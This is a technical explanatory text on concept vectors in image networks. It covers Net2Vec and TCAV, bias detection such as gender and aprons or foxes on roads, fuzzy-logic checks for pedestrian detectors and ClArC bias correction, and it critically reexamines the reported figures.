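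Even so, the score of 0.81 doesn't show that AlexNet has trouble telling dogs from cats. Net2Vec trains the dog vector only on photographs of dogs, few of which also contain a cat, so training rarely penalises the vector for responding to cats. If a network had one filter for fur, one for dogs' faces and one for cats' faces, the dog and cat vectors could both give the fur filter a large weight even though the other two filters separate the animals perfectly.

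Masks can also overlap. A dog's muzzle, ears and tail all lie inside the mask for "dog", which helps explain why their mask vectors are close to the one for "dog". Wheels make up a large part of a bicycle, so the similarity of 0.86 between "wheel" and "bicycle" may come as much from shared pixels as from the network.

The word "biased" therefore has two meanings here. An unexpected similarity between mask vectors suggests that the network represents two kinds of object alike and might confuse them. An unexpected similarity between whole-image vectors suggests that the network or the example set associates things that occur together. To rule out the example set as the cause, the engineer can add photographs of roads without wheels and of wheels away from roads, then fit the vectors again. To rule out label overlap, they can leave out the pixels or photographs that count as positive for both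 concepts. If the similarity persists, the two things may just look alike, and the engineer can tell whether this is a fault only by checking the network's actual mistakes.

Deciding which similarities are unexpected also requires a baseline. Fong and Vedaldi computed the similarities among 501 concepts in each network and compared them with those from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and Word2Vec, which learns word vectors from text. Whole-image vectors agreed with these sources better than mask vectors did. This makes sense for Word2Vec, which also learns from things that occur together. A pair of concepts that is close in the network but far apart in both sources would be worth inspecting more closely.

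Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, checked whether networks reproduce the expected similarities between body parts. She trained mask vectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in AlexNet, VGG16 and the object detector Mask R-CNN. As expected, "hand" was relatively close to "arm" and "foot" to "leg", while "eye" differed most from the rest. But she made the label masks from joint positions, with a line along each limb for "arm" and a dot at the wrist for "hand". The dot lies at the end of the line, so the labels themselves make these two vectors more similar.

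### Adding and subtracting concepts

Word vectors are known for analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Fong and Vedaldi tried the same arithmetic with their mask vectors, after scaling each to length 1:

| Combination | Closest concepts |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky 0.17, patio 0.10, greenhouse 0.10 |
| grass − green | earth 0.22, path 0.21, brown 0.18 |
| tree − wood | plant 0.36, flower 0.29, brush 0.29 |
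| person − torso | foot 0.12, hand 0.10, grass 0.09 |

The results look sensible, but the scores are low. If they are cosine similarities, chance alone could produce a score of 0.17. Among 682 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, the one closest to any given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.2. The ranking is better evidence, because "sky" came first among all the concepts, with a clear lead over "patio".

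Even the high rank of "sky" doesn't require an analogy. Its score is its similarity to "grass" plus its similarity to "blue", minus its similarity to "green", so it will rank high if it is close to "blue" and unrelated to the other two. The sky is often blue, so the two concepts share many pixels. An engineer could check whether "blue" alone explains the result by looking up its neighbours. "Grass" and "blue" should both be much closer to the combination than "sky" is, but they are missing from the results, so Fong and Vedaldi presumably left out the concepts they started with.

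Schwalbe's review credits Net2Vec and TCAV with showing that such relations also hold for concept vectors, but four examples without a success rate are too few to support this. They suggest that the vectors carry some information about how concepts are related, but they don't justify using the arithmetic to diagnose a bias.

### Sensitivity to gender and ethnicity

TCAV measures how often a small step along a concept vector raises a class score. Kim and colleagues applied it to the widely used image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3, with concepts that were not among the networks' classes. They found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". They also tested vectors for four ethnic groups on the class "ping-pong ball" and confirmed other researchers' observation that the class was linked to one group in particular.

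These scores show that a small step towards "female" raises the apron score for most photographs of aprons. They don't show how large the effect is, whether the network overlooks aprons on men, or whether gender itself is responsible. If the photographs of women show more kitchens or more clothes tied at the waist than the comparison photographs, the vector will encode these too. Such a correlation probably also distorted the TCAV score for colour in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars. A stricter test would compare the apron scores for photographs of men and women in the same aprons and settings.

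Kim and colleagues observed that the signal for ethnicity grew stronger in layers closer to the output. Part of this increase may come from the method, since TCAV scores tend towards 0 or 1 near the output whatever the concept.

Links of this kind also occur for classes of objects. In a TCAV test with only 30 pictures per concept, "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. Other researchers had earlier generated images of what a network associates with dumbbells, and these showed an arm holding the weight. Because two quite different methods agree, the TCAV result is less likely to be an artefact of the 30 pictures. The link probably arises because photographs of dumbbells often include an arm.

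In another example from the same paper, Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of "model women" and used it to sort photographs of neckties by cosine similarity. The three closest all showed women wearing neckties. This shows only that the vector can pick out women. The sorting doesn't use a class score, so it can't show whether gender affects how the network recognises neckties. They also found that a vector for "CEO" ranked pinstripes first among photographs of stripes, probably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits. Kim and colleagues suggest using such sorting to reveal biases in the example images.

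### A medical classifier

Kim and colleagues also studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use to diagnose this level and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less importance for level 1.

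The concept score is a useful clue, but it doesn't fully explain the error. A high concept score for level 1 means that more signs of these aneurysms would raise the network's output for level 1, which on its own would make the network choose level 1 more often. The error would occur if the aneurysms raised the output for level 2 even more, so the engineer should compare the sizes of the derivatives for both levels.

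This case differs from gender and aprons because the aneurysms are a legitimate sign of the disease. Some patients at level 1 may have these aneurysms, and their vector may overlap with the vector for the smaller aneurysms typical of level 1. The engineer would need to rule out both possibilities before calling the sensitivity a fault.

### Does a vector work equally well at every size?

A pedestrian detector that represents distant people badly could be dangerous even if its average performance is good. Schwalbe's study of body parts tested whether vectors work equally well for people of different sizes in the image. MS COCO doesn't record distances, so she estimated each person's height in pixels from the marked joints, using standard body proportions. She then formed size categories within which heights differ by at most a factor of about two:

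| Category | Height relative to the image |
|---|---|
| Far | 0.20–0.38 |
| Middle | 0.38–0.71 |
| Close | 0.71–1.33 |

Each category had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples of every body part. There were many more distant people than close ones, which roughly made up for the distant people's smaller masks and kept close people from dominating the training.

Schwalbe first trained vectors on all sizes together and tested them on each size category separately. The IoU varied, but by no more than she expected from the effect of small object size on IoU. If a predicted mask for a square of 8 by 8 pixels is one pixel too far to the right, the overlap is 56 pixels and the combined area is 72, which gives an IoU of 0.78. For a square of 2 by 2 pixels, the same error gives an IoU of 2/6, or 0.33. A lower IoU for distant people can therefore result from the measure and the coarse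 grid, even if the network represents distant and nearby people equally well.

In a second test, she trained separate vectors on each size. They were often no better on their own category than the general vector, and sometimes worse, which suggests that the network represents different sizes in partly the same way. In the best layers, the separate vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 to the general one, with "far" deviating most. That isn't especially high, since Net2Vec's vectors for "dog" and "cat" in AlexNet reached 0.81, so the vectors' performance is better evidence of a shared representation than their similarity.

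Schwalbe concludes that the representation of body parts is mostly independent of size. This doesn't contradict the separate clusters that Mikriukov and colleagues found for nearby and distant cars, because several clusters can lie on the same side of one plane. However, Schwalbe could estimate the height of only about 46% of the annotated people, since very small people and crowds have no marked joints. She also discarded anyone shorter than a fifth of the image. On a road, the people left out may be the ones a detector is most likely to miss.

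To check whether the gap between small and large people comes from the measure or from a fault in the network, the engineer could shrink each true mask to the size of the layer's grid, enlarge it again and compute its IoU with the original. This shows roughly how well a perfect vector could do at each size. If a gap remains after accounting for this limit, it would be worth investigating, provided that the masks are equally accurate for small and large people.

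### Checking detections against rules

Uneven performance can also show up as a contradiction between a network's inner layers and its output. Schwalbe's thesis on safety in automated driving gives the example requirement that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. A typical detector has no output for "eye", but a concept vector can provide one.

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) tested the rule that body parts belong to a person. They trained vectors for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles in two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. At every pixel, the vectors give a score *a* between 0 and 1 for "there is a body part here". The score *b* for "there is a person here" is the detector's confidence in the person box that contains the pixel, or 0 if the pixel is in no such box.

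Ordinary logic would turn both scores into yes or no before checking the rule. Fuzzy logic keeps them as degrees of truth and gives the rule itself a degree of truth. One version, product logic, computes it as

truth(body part → person) = 1 − *a* + *a·b*

A second version, Łukasiewicz logic, uses 1 − *a* + *b*, capped at 1. The table shows the results for four pixels with invented scores.

| Pixel | *a* (body part) | *b* (person) | Ordinary logic | Łukasiewicz | Product |
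|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye of a detected person | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Eye of a missed person | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Faint eye of a missed person | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Empty road | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The faint eye doesn't count in ordinary logic because 0.45 is below the threshold of 0.5, but it still counts as a partial violation in fuzzy logic. The result depends on how "implies" is defined, though. Another common definition in product logic is *b*/*a*, capped at 1. On the empty road it gives 0.01/0.04, or 0.25, which would look like a serious violation. Schwalbe and colleagues found that definitions of this type caused many false alarms.

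They used the rule to flag images in which a detector had missed part of a person. At each pixel, the alarm value is 1 minus the truth of the rule. They averaged it over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and took the highest average in the image. An image counted as faulty if, judged against people's true boxes, the detector had missed at least half the pixels in some window. They reported that 27.7% of images were faulty. Their other results fit this figure only for Mask R-CNN and imply a share of nearly 60% for EfficientDet.

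In Schwalbe and colleagues' experiments, a single rule was at best slightly better at finding detection errors than flagging every image, so a more modest conclusion is justified than theirs that one rule can uncover a substantial proportion of these errors. They summarise performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty images that the rule flags). The best F1 was 0.47 for Mask R-CNN and 0.76 for EfficientDet, while flagging every image would give 0.43 and about 0.74, respectively. At one setting for EfficientDet, the rule reached a recall of at least 98% with a precision of at least 60%, which is also hardly better than flagging everything.

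The rule is more useful when it flags only the clearest violations. For EfficientDet, a strict setting reached a precision of at least 95% while catching at least 10% of the faulty images. This could help an engineer choose images to inspect by hand. At the default threshold of 0.5, fuzzy logic raised EfficientDet's F1 from 0.42 to as much as 0.59, but with tuned thresholds the difference almost disappeared.

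Averaging the truth of the rule over all pixels gives a consistency score for a whole network. With product logic, Mask R-CNN scored 0.992 and EfficientDet 0.982. Both scores are close to 1 because the rule is true wherever there is no body part, which is most of any image. The amounts by which they fall short of 1 are more informative to compare, and EfficientDet's (0.018) is more than twice Mask R-CNN's (0.008).

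Schwalbe and colleagues inspected the images with the worst scores by hand. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a partly hidden person, while EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. An engineer could address these specific weaknesses with more training images of partly hidden people.

But a violation can also come from a poor concept vector. With tuned thresholds, the vectors in Mask R-CNN had IoUs of 0.44 for eyes and only 0.18 for wrists. A coarse mask can also spill over the edge of a person's box and cause a false alarm. The rule can also be wrong, because animals and puppets have eyes and limbs too. Mask R-CNN appeared to confuse their features with those of people. Before attributing a violation to the detector, the engineer should check that the flagged region contains a human body part.

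The reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, is meant to find detections where no person exists. Such mistakes were rare, at 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's detections and 0.03% of EfficientDet's. The best F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.12, although the rule worked better for larger boxes.

### Suppressing a known bias

Once an engineer has confirmed a bias, a concept vector can help to remove it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) addresses the Clever Hans effect, in which an image classifier relies on a feature that happens to accompany a class in the training data. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but actually read its examiner's body language. Deleting the affected images and retraining would also discard any useful information they contain.

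Anders and colleagues instead train a concept vector for the unwanted feature, which they call an artefact, and change the activations along it:

*a′* = *a* + γ*h*

*h* is the vector and γ sets the size of the change. Suppose *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and an image with a timestamp has activations (5, 5), so its value along *h* is 7. If images without a timestamp average 2 along *h*, γ is −5 and the new activations are (2, 1), whose value along *h* is 2. This method, P-ClArC, applies the correction whenever the network is used and needs almost no training. The alternative, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to the activations of images from all classes while training the network further. The timestamp then no longer helps to identify any class, so the network must use other features. Anders and colleagues report that their methods significantly reduced reliance on artefacts in several datasets, including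 photographs of faces and skin lesions.

The correction can fail if the vector points in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with *x₁* = *s* + *d* and *x₂* = *d*, an ordinary classifier detects the signal *s* with weights (1, −1). Removing this direction from the activations leaves *s*/2 + *d* in both filters. An output that adds the two filters still equals *s* + 2*d*, so the correction has no effect on it.

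*From Hope to Safety* measured how often this might matter by adding artefacts to images and comparing the average change in activations with the vectors. In VGG16, covariance-based vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 to that change, while the ordinary ones stayed below 0.6. Heatmaps of where each vector responded looked equally sensible for both types on the same datasets, so a vector can highlight the right part of an image and still be a poor direction for a correction.

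The paper also replaces the change in activations with a penalty on the squared derivative along the artefact's vector. Pahde and colleagues used this penalty to repair their melanoma classifier. The layers up to the one with the vector stay frozen during the repair, because changing them would make the vector lose its meaning.

Unlike the two earlier methods, the penalty can apply to a single class. This would suit the retinopathy network, where aneurysms should count for less at level 1 but remain good evidence for level 2. If the penalty is meant to cover all classes, adding up their scores can hide a bias, because opposite effects cancel. Suppose a timestamp raises the score for melanoma at a rate of 3 and lowers the score for harmless moles at the same rate. The sum doesn't change, so there is no penalty. To avoid this, *From Hope to Safety* gives each class score a random sign for every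 image before adding them up. The squared derivative is then 0 half the time and 36 the other half, so on average the sensitivity to the timestamp is penalized.

One of the paper's tests involved a bias already present in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Many dark-haired men in the collection wear suits, and networks learned to treat a collar as evidence against blonde hair. In heatmaps of the corrected networks, the penalty reduced the importance of such features more reliably than the other methods. But Anders and colleagues warn that a network's heatmaps can change arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same, so training against an explanation doesn't guarantee a real correction. The same caution applies to a derivative, which measures only very small changes. More convincing evidence would be that the corrected network makes fewer mistakes on blonde people with collars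 and no more on anyone else.

Such a test also protects against correcting the wrong thing. If the vector for "collar" partly encodes short hair or a dark background, the penalty will suppress those too. If the original finding was only an artefact of the example set, the correction can damage a network that had no bias.

More recent work combines correction with rule checking. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) aims to make networks more robust by searching for violations of properties expressed in terms of concepts, and a 2026 paper with the same title uses attacks on such properties to counter learned shortcuts. Both approaches depend on the quality of the concept vectors, because an altered image can break a rule when the vector for "eye" gives a wrong result, even if the detector still works correctly.

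## How image backgrounds enter a concept embedding

Photographs of foxes usually show them in fields or woods and seldom on roads. A vector for "fox" learned from such photographs may partly detect fields, or work properly only when the fox is in one. That would be a problem for a car's camera, which has to detect foxes on the road. Testing the vector on more photographs from the same source won't reveal the flaw, because those foxes are in fields too. Vitry et al. describe the same danger for whole networks, whose shortcuts can stay hidden when the held-out images share the correlation that the network learned.

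### Whole images and masks

A whole-image label doesn't mark which part of a photograph is the fox, so grass is as good a clue as fur whenever the two appear together. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a classifier can recognise an object after training on positive examples that don't contain it. For each of 148 kinds of object from Broden, they trained a classifier on ResNet-50's activations, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second classifier, using as positive examples 50 photographs that the first had wrongly accepted as showing the object. The second classifier recognised the object in new photographs with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing.

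High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents its concept. The experiment is less informative about backgrounds, because some of the wrongly accepted photographs probably showed similar objects, such as a truck in place of a car. The two classifiers' vectors also had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". But some of this similarity comes from the experiment's design, since both classifiers used the same negative examples and the first selected the positive examples for the second.

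Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found more direct evidence by generating images that strongly activate each vector. The images for whole-image vectors contained more road around cars, water around boats and grass around horses than the images for vectors trained with masks. The whole-image vector for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a photograph, perhaps because sky in the corners suggests an outdoor scene.

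Masks help because they label the grass around the fox as negative, but backgrounds can still affect the vector. The vector may not learn to reject a background that is missing from its examples. For example, the cat vector fitted to the photograph with the dog marked the sofa as cat, because fitting that photograph did not require subtracting the cushion filter. An activation pixel also depends on more of the image than its own position, and in a vision transformer it can depend on the whole image. A filter may therefore respond to a fox only when there is grass around it.

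Suppose one filter responds to fur and another mainly to fur surrounded by grass. The table gives weighted sums for invented activations, and a position counts as fox when its sum exceeds 3.

| Position | (Fur, fur in grass) | Trained on fields, weights (1, 1) | Trained on varied backgrounds, weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in a field | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Grass | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Fox on a road | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
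| Asphalt | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

The vector trained on images of foxes in fields misses the fox on the road, although the fur filter responds to it as strongly as to a fox in a field. Training on varied backgrounds solves this. But if the fur filter responded less to foxes on roads, so that the fox and the asphalt had the same activations, no weights could separate them.

### Replacing the backgrounds

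In their 2025 study of background bias, Schwalbe and colleagues tried to separate bias that comes from the examples used to learn a concept vector from bias in the network itself. They used masks to cut objects out of photographs, placed the objects on new backgrounds, and measured how well the vector segmented them, using intersection over union (IoU). They consider the vector biased if its IoU depends on the background. They then trained new vectors on objects with random backgrounds. If the new vectors do better, at least part of the bias came from the examples and can be removed. They attribute any remaining bias to the network.

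The objects came from Pascal VOC and ImageNetS50. The researchers used 50 training and 20 test photographs for each of the 20 concepts in Pascal VOC, and 10 training and 10 test photographs for each of the 50 concepts in ImageNetS50.

They made new backgrounds in three ways. The simplest was to paste the object onto a photograph from Places205, a large collection of scenes. The second was to make a Voronoi patchwork. They picked eight random points, divided the image into cells according to which point was nearest, and filled each cell with a randomly shifted piece of a scene. The third was to generate scenes such as jungles, deserts and outer space with Würstchen, a text-to-image model.

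The test used scenes from Places205, sorted into ten groups. The "road" group consists of highways and crosswalks, "field" of wheat fields and golf courses, and "machinery" only of engine rooms.

A scene can already contain the concept. If a highway photograph shows a car, a vector for "car" that correctly marks it gets a lower IoU, because the mask covers only the pasted car. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore ran the scenes through a vision transformer and discarded any for which the concept was among its top five predictions. This filter probably also discards scenes that contain no fox but that a network associates with foxes, and those are the scenes where a biased vector should do best. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the objects from ImageNet photographs and filled in the gaps. Some networks still ranked the missing object among their top five predictions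 for up to about 40% of the scenes. Schwalbe and colleagues report the same trends without the filter, but with lower IoUs.

They tested VGG16 and the six networks from the study of local vectors, using an early, a middle and a late layer of each. For every concept, they trained Net2Vec vectors and GloCEs, which are averages of vectors fitted to single images. The table shows the mean IoUs.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
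|---|---|---|---|
| GloCE | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Net2Vec | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Mikriukov and colleagues had found the opposite, that the averages did worse than Net2Vec in every layer they compared. The newer study used a different loss and fewer images per concept, and either could explain the reversal, which persisted with longer training.

### Training on varied backgrounds

Vectors trained on randomized backgrounds outlined objects better on new backgrounds than the original vectors did. The improvement appeared with both methods and at every depth, and was clearest in early layers. On the original photographs, the new vectors did as well or almost as well as the original ones. Cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people were among the concepts that improved most consistently.

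One new background per training photograph was enough. Using 4, 8 or 32 didn't raise the IoU, and going from 1 to 4 lowered it slightly. Voronoi patchworks, which can show several scenes at once, had no clear advantage over plain pasting. Fifty photographs with one new scene each already provide 50 scenes, and every scene supplies many background positions to learn from, which may explain why more variety didn't help. Because one background per photograph is enough, the method adds little work once the masks exist.

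Some of the improvement may come from the pasting itself. Pasted objects had visible seams in both the training and test images, so a vector could score better by detecting the edges of cut-outs. Seams affect what networks learn. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) reports that they substantially degraded object detectors trained on pasted images. Training on copies of the same scene with different kinds of blending raised the detectors' average precision by 8 points over no blending.

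The new vectors did well on the original photographs, which have no seams. This suggests that seams weren't their main cue. Pasting an unrelated object, such as a chair, into every training and test image would check this directly, because a seam would then no longer identify the fox.

Training on randomized backgrounds also produced vectors clearly different, by cosine similarity, from those trained on the original photographs, and the three kinds of background produced different vectors from one another. This is weaker evidence of bias than the IoUs, because Schwalbe had earlier found that training the same concept twice can produce noticeably different vectors, and the newer study's only reference value is a vector's similarity of 1 to itself. A better baseline would be the similarity between two vectors trained on different halves of the original photographs.

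Vectors fitted to single images differed the most when the background changed, as expected, but averaging them removed most of the difference.

### Are animals harder to find on roads?

The study's most alarming claim is that concept vectors, even those for wild animals, do worse on road scenes. The study's tables show the percentage by which a concept's IoU on each background differs from its IoU on random backgrounds, averaged over the late layers of all seven networks. For example, an IoU of 0.44 on roads and 0.45 on random backgrounds would appear as −2.2%.

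These are the results for the six animals in Pascal VOC, using Net2Vec vectors trained on the original photographs. The last row gives the simple mean of each column, which the paper doesn't include.

| Concept | Field | Road | Engine room | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −1.9 | +2.1 | −0.3 | +10.6 |
| Sheep | +7.0 | +1.2 | −10.4 | +17.5 |
| Cow | +8.8 | +0.2 | −17.9 | +14.7 |
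| Horse | +8.0 | −0.1 | −15.1 | +7.9 |
| Dog | +3.5 | −1.1 | −13.2 | −2.6 |
| Bird | +7.1 | −2.0 | −18.7 | +21.2 |
| Average of all 20 concepts | +7.1 | −2.4 | −18.3 | +4.0 |

On roads, the average concept lost 2.4% of its IoU, which is only about 0.01 at an IoU of 0.45. All six animals did better than average, and three of them gained. The largest losses were for boats (−10.9%), bottles (−8.2%) and cars (−6.8%), though the loss for cars may be partly due to unlabelled cars that the filter missed.

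With GloCEs, the average loss on roads was only 0.5%. Birds and sheep lost 2.2%, while the other four animals gained. Chairs lost 6.6% on roads with Net2Vec but gained 6.7% with GloCEs. Each of these figures is based on only 20 test photographs and comes without a margin of error, so a change of one or two per cent means little.

Pascal VOC has no foxes, but ImageNetS50 does. The next table shows the results for GloCEs, again with averages calculated from the paper's columns.

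| Background | Average of all 50 concepts | Red fox | Wild boar | Siamese cat | Container ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | +4.7 | +4.8 | +4.6 | +0.3 | +14.9 |
| Snow | +2.9 | +8.9 | +0.6 | −2.3 | +13.9 |
| Road | −2.7 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Architecture | −3.3 | −3.1 | −0.4 | +0.9 | −8.5 |
| Indoors | −9.4 | −12.7 | −8.3 | +2.5 | −14.8 |
| Engine room | about −13 | −15.8 | −11.1 | −2.2 | −24.9 |

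Schwalbe and colleagues say the red fox concept gains on field backgrounds and loses on roads, and think the vector most probably uses the field as evidence for the fox. The numbers don't support this explanation. The fox gained 4.8% on fields, but the average concept gained 4.7%, and container ships gained three times as much, although few training photographs can have shown ships in wheat fields. On roads, the fox did slightly better than average. Among other wild animals, wood rabbits changed by −1.8%, bears by −2.0% and elephants by −2.8%, so none did clearly worse than average. With Net2Vec, the average loss on roads was also about 2.7%.

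Fields are probably easy backgrounds because they are fairly uniform, so a vector marks little of them by mistake. Engine rooms, which are full of edges and textures, lowered the IoU for nearly every concept.

To look for a bias specific to foxes, the engineer can subtract the average change on each background from the fox's change on that background. This leaves +0.1 for fields, +0.3 for roads, −3.3 for indoor scenes and +6.0 for snow. Snow is therefore the best candidate for a fox bias, though an orange animal may simply stand out against white.

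The subtraction is only a rough correction, because some concepts are more sensitive than others to any change of background. With Net2Vec, the figures for boats ranged from −37.9% to +21.1% across the ten groups of scenes, but those for cats ranged only from −4.2% to +8.4%. Object size may explain part of this difference. Suppose a vector finds the whole object, and the share of the background it wrongly marks rises from 5% to 10%. The IoU falls from 0.97 to 0.94 if the object covers 60% of the image, but from 0.69 to 0.53 if it covers 10%.

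Size can't explain why the IoU would rise for some concepts when it falls for most, so such rises are better evidence. Indoor scenes lowered the IoU for most concepts, but with Net2Vec they raised it for cats (+8.4%), TV monitors (+5.4%), sofas (+2.2%) and potted plants (+2.0%), which people usually photograph indoors. Unlabelled cats or sofas in the scenes can't explain the gains either, since they would lower the IoU.

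These vectors probably encode something about the backgrounds in their examples. But the cat vector may only have learned to reject walls and carpets, rather than using them as evidence for a cat. IoU can't distinguish these two cases because it combines missed parts of the cat with background wrongly marked as cat. Counting the two kinds of error separately would help.

For most of the animals, whether the background changed at all mattered more than whether the new background was a road. On average, the six animals in Pascal VOC had an IoU about 12% higher on their original photographs than on random backgrounds, compared with 4% for all concepts. This is consistent with animal vectors depending on animals' usual surroundings, but the original photographs also differ from the others in having no pasted objects.

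### Other reasons for a remaining drop

If the fox vector still does worse on roads after training on randomized backgrounds, Schwalbe and colleagues would take this as a sign of bias in the network, but it could have other causes. Their paper gives scores for individual backgrounds only for vectors trained on the original photographs, so it doesn't show which drops in score remained after training on randomized backgrounds.

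Pasting is one possible cause. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced a control for it, comparing objects pasted onto backgrounds from other images of the same class with objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. ResNet-50 sorted the original photographs into nine broad classes with 96.2% accuracy, which fell to 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Only the 6.0-point difference between the two pasted sets measures the effect of a mismatched background. The larger drop of 13.9 points, from the originals to the same-class backgrounds, came from cutting and pasting, including errors in the automatic cut-outs. Across the five ImageNet-trained networks tested, the mismatch lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

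The engineer should therefore compare a fox pasted onto a road with the same fox pasted onto a new field, not with the untouched photograph. The field and road columns in the tables above give this comparison. Seams could still vary between backgrounds, for instance because a sunlit fox contrasts more with a dark engine room. Bersch and colleagues examined this in 30,000 pasted images by measuring the jumps in brightness and colour along each object's edge. Accounting for these jumps changed their estimate of the effect of mismatched backgrounds by less than 1%.

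Schwalbe and colleagues argue that pasted images need to look realistic only locally, because a vector classifies one position at a time. This is only partly right, since a position's activations can depend on a large part of the image. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, pastes objects more carefully by softening the edge of each cut-out and matching its brightness to the new surroundings. Wrong shadows and perspective are harder to fix.

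Clutter can also cause a drop that has nothing to do with a learned link between foxes and fields. In an engine room, a pipe or cable may happen to produce activations similar to a fox's. This limitation of the network affects most concepts, and photographs of foxes in engine rooms wouldn't necessarily help. The average change across many concepts is a reasonable estimate of how much of the drop clutter causes.

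Another possible cause is that the classifier is linear. The network may clearly distinguish foxes from grass and from asphalt, but in such different ways that no single plane separates all the foxes from both backgrounds, as with the striped and plain animals.

The engineer can test for this by training one vector only on foxes pasted onto roads. If that vector outlines new foxes on roads well, the network represents them there, and the difficulty is finding a single vector that works for all backgrounds. If it also fails, a curved boundary is worth trying before concluding that the network doesn't represent foxes on roads.

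### Does the network have the same bias?

Even when a concept vector's bias can be removed, the network itself can be biased. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the bird was either a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. The network relied heavily on the background, and its accuracy was only 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background.

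The researchers then froze all the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on images in which every combination was equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%. The last layer is a linear classifier, much like a whole-image concept vector, so the network must already have contained features that identify the bird regardless of background. Its original last layer gave too much weight to the background. A "waterbird" vector trained on varied backgrounds could therefore do well in the original network, even though the network's predictions were badly biased.

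Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the biases they measure can be used to find images on which the network itself fails. No one appears to have published a direct replication or a test of that possibility, but related work shows that networks use backgrounds. Dreyer et al. (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection Through Concept-Specific Explanations*, located background features that contribute to the output of segmentation networks and object detectors.

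Bersch and colleagues measured how failures increase as the background becomes less fitting. They removed the original objects from 260 scenes and pasted in others, producing about 954,000 images. They measured how well an object fitted a scene by the cosine similarity between the last-layer weight vectors of its class and the removed object's class, averaged over ten networks.

All 35 networks tested became less accurate as the fit got worse. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower at the worst fit than at the best, depending on the network. In some scenes, though, accuracy rose as the fit got worse, and these were more often human surroundings, the group that includes roads, than natural ones. This is another reason not to assume that roads are especially difficult.

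They also applied a vision transformer's final class weights to the vector for each image patch. In most of the additional errors on poorly fitting backgrounds, few patches supported the correct class. A concept vector would probably also do badly on these images, so its IoU might predict the failure.

In other cases, many patches supported the correct class but the network gave the wrong answer. The correct class was among its five best guesses in 98.7% of these cases. Bersch and colleagues corrected 4,277 of them with a rule that sometimes chose the runner-up if the patches supporting it formed a compact group, but the rule also made 456 correct predictions wrong. They tuned it on the same images, so it may do worse on new ones. These cases show that a concept can be easy to find in the patches of an image the network misclassifies. An engineer who looked only at a concept vector's IoU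 could miss such failures.

To find out whether a fox vector's bias predicts a detector's failures, the engineer could run the detector on the same pasted images used to test the vector. If the detector misses more foxes on the backgrounds where the vector's IoU drops, the vector is a useful warning. The engineer should compare each fox with itself on different backgrounds, because small or blurred foxes are hard for both the vector and the detector and would otherwise create a correlation even if the background had no effect.

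## How the choice of examples and layer changes the result

A concept vector depends on many choices besides the background. The engineer also chooses the negative examples, the number of images and the layer, while the software selects images and starting weights at random. Different choices might have produced a different vector, and a finding based on the original might not have held up. To find out, the engineer can recompute the vector with one choice changed at a time.

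### Which positive images

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares two sources of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal, using the same network and method for both. Both sources are parts of Broden. The network is a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

TCAV vectors for 32 concepts, learned separately from ADE20k and Pascal, detected their concepts well. Their average AUC, the chance that a vector scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it, was 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

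The two vectors may still detect the same thing. If two filters both respond to ceilings, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) detect ceilings equally well, although their cosine similarity is 0. A classifier's weights also cancel out whatever else varies in its examples, and that differs between the two sources. Testing each vector on the other source's images would show whether they detect the same thing. But the result weakens findings that depend on the angle between vectors. If two vectors for "rock" can have a low similarity, then a low similarity between "rock" and "mountain" is weak evidence that the network represents them as unrelated concepts.

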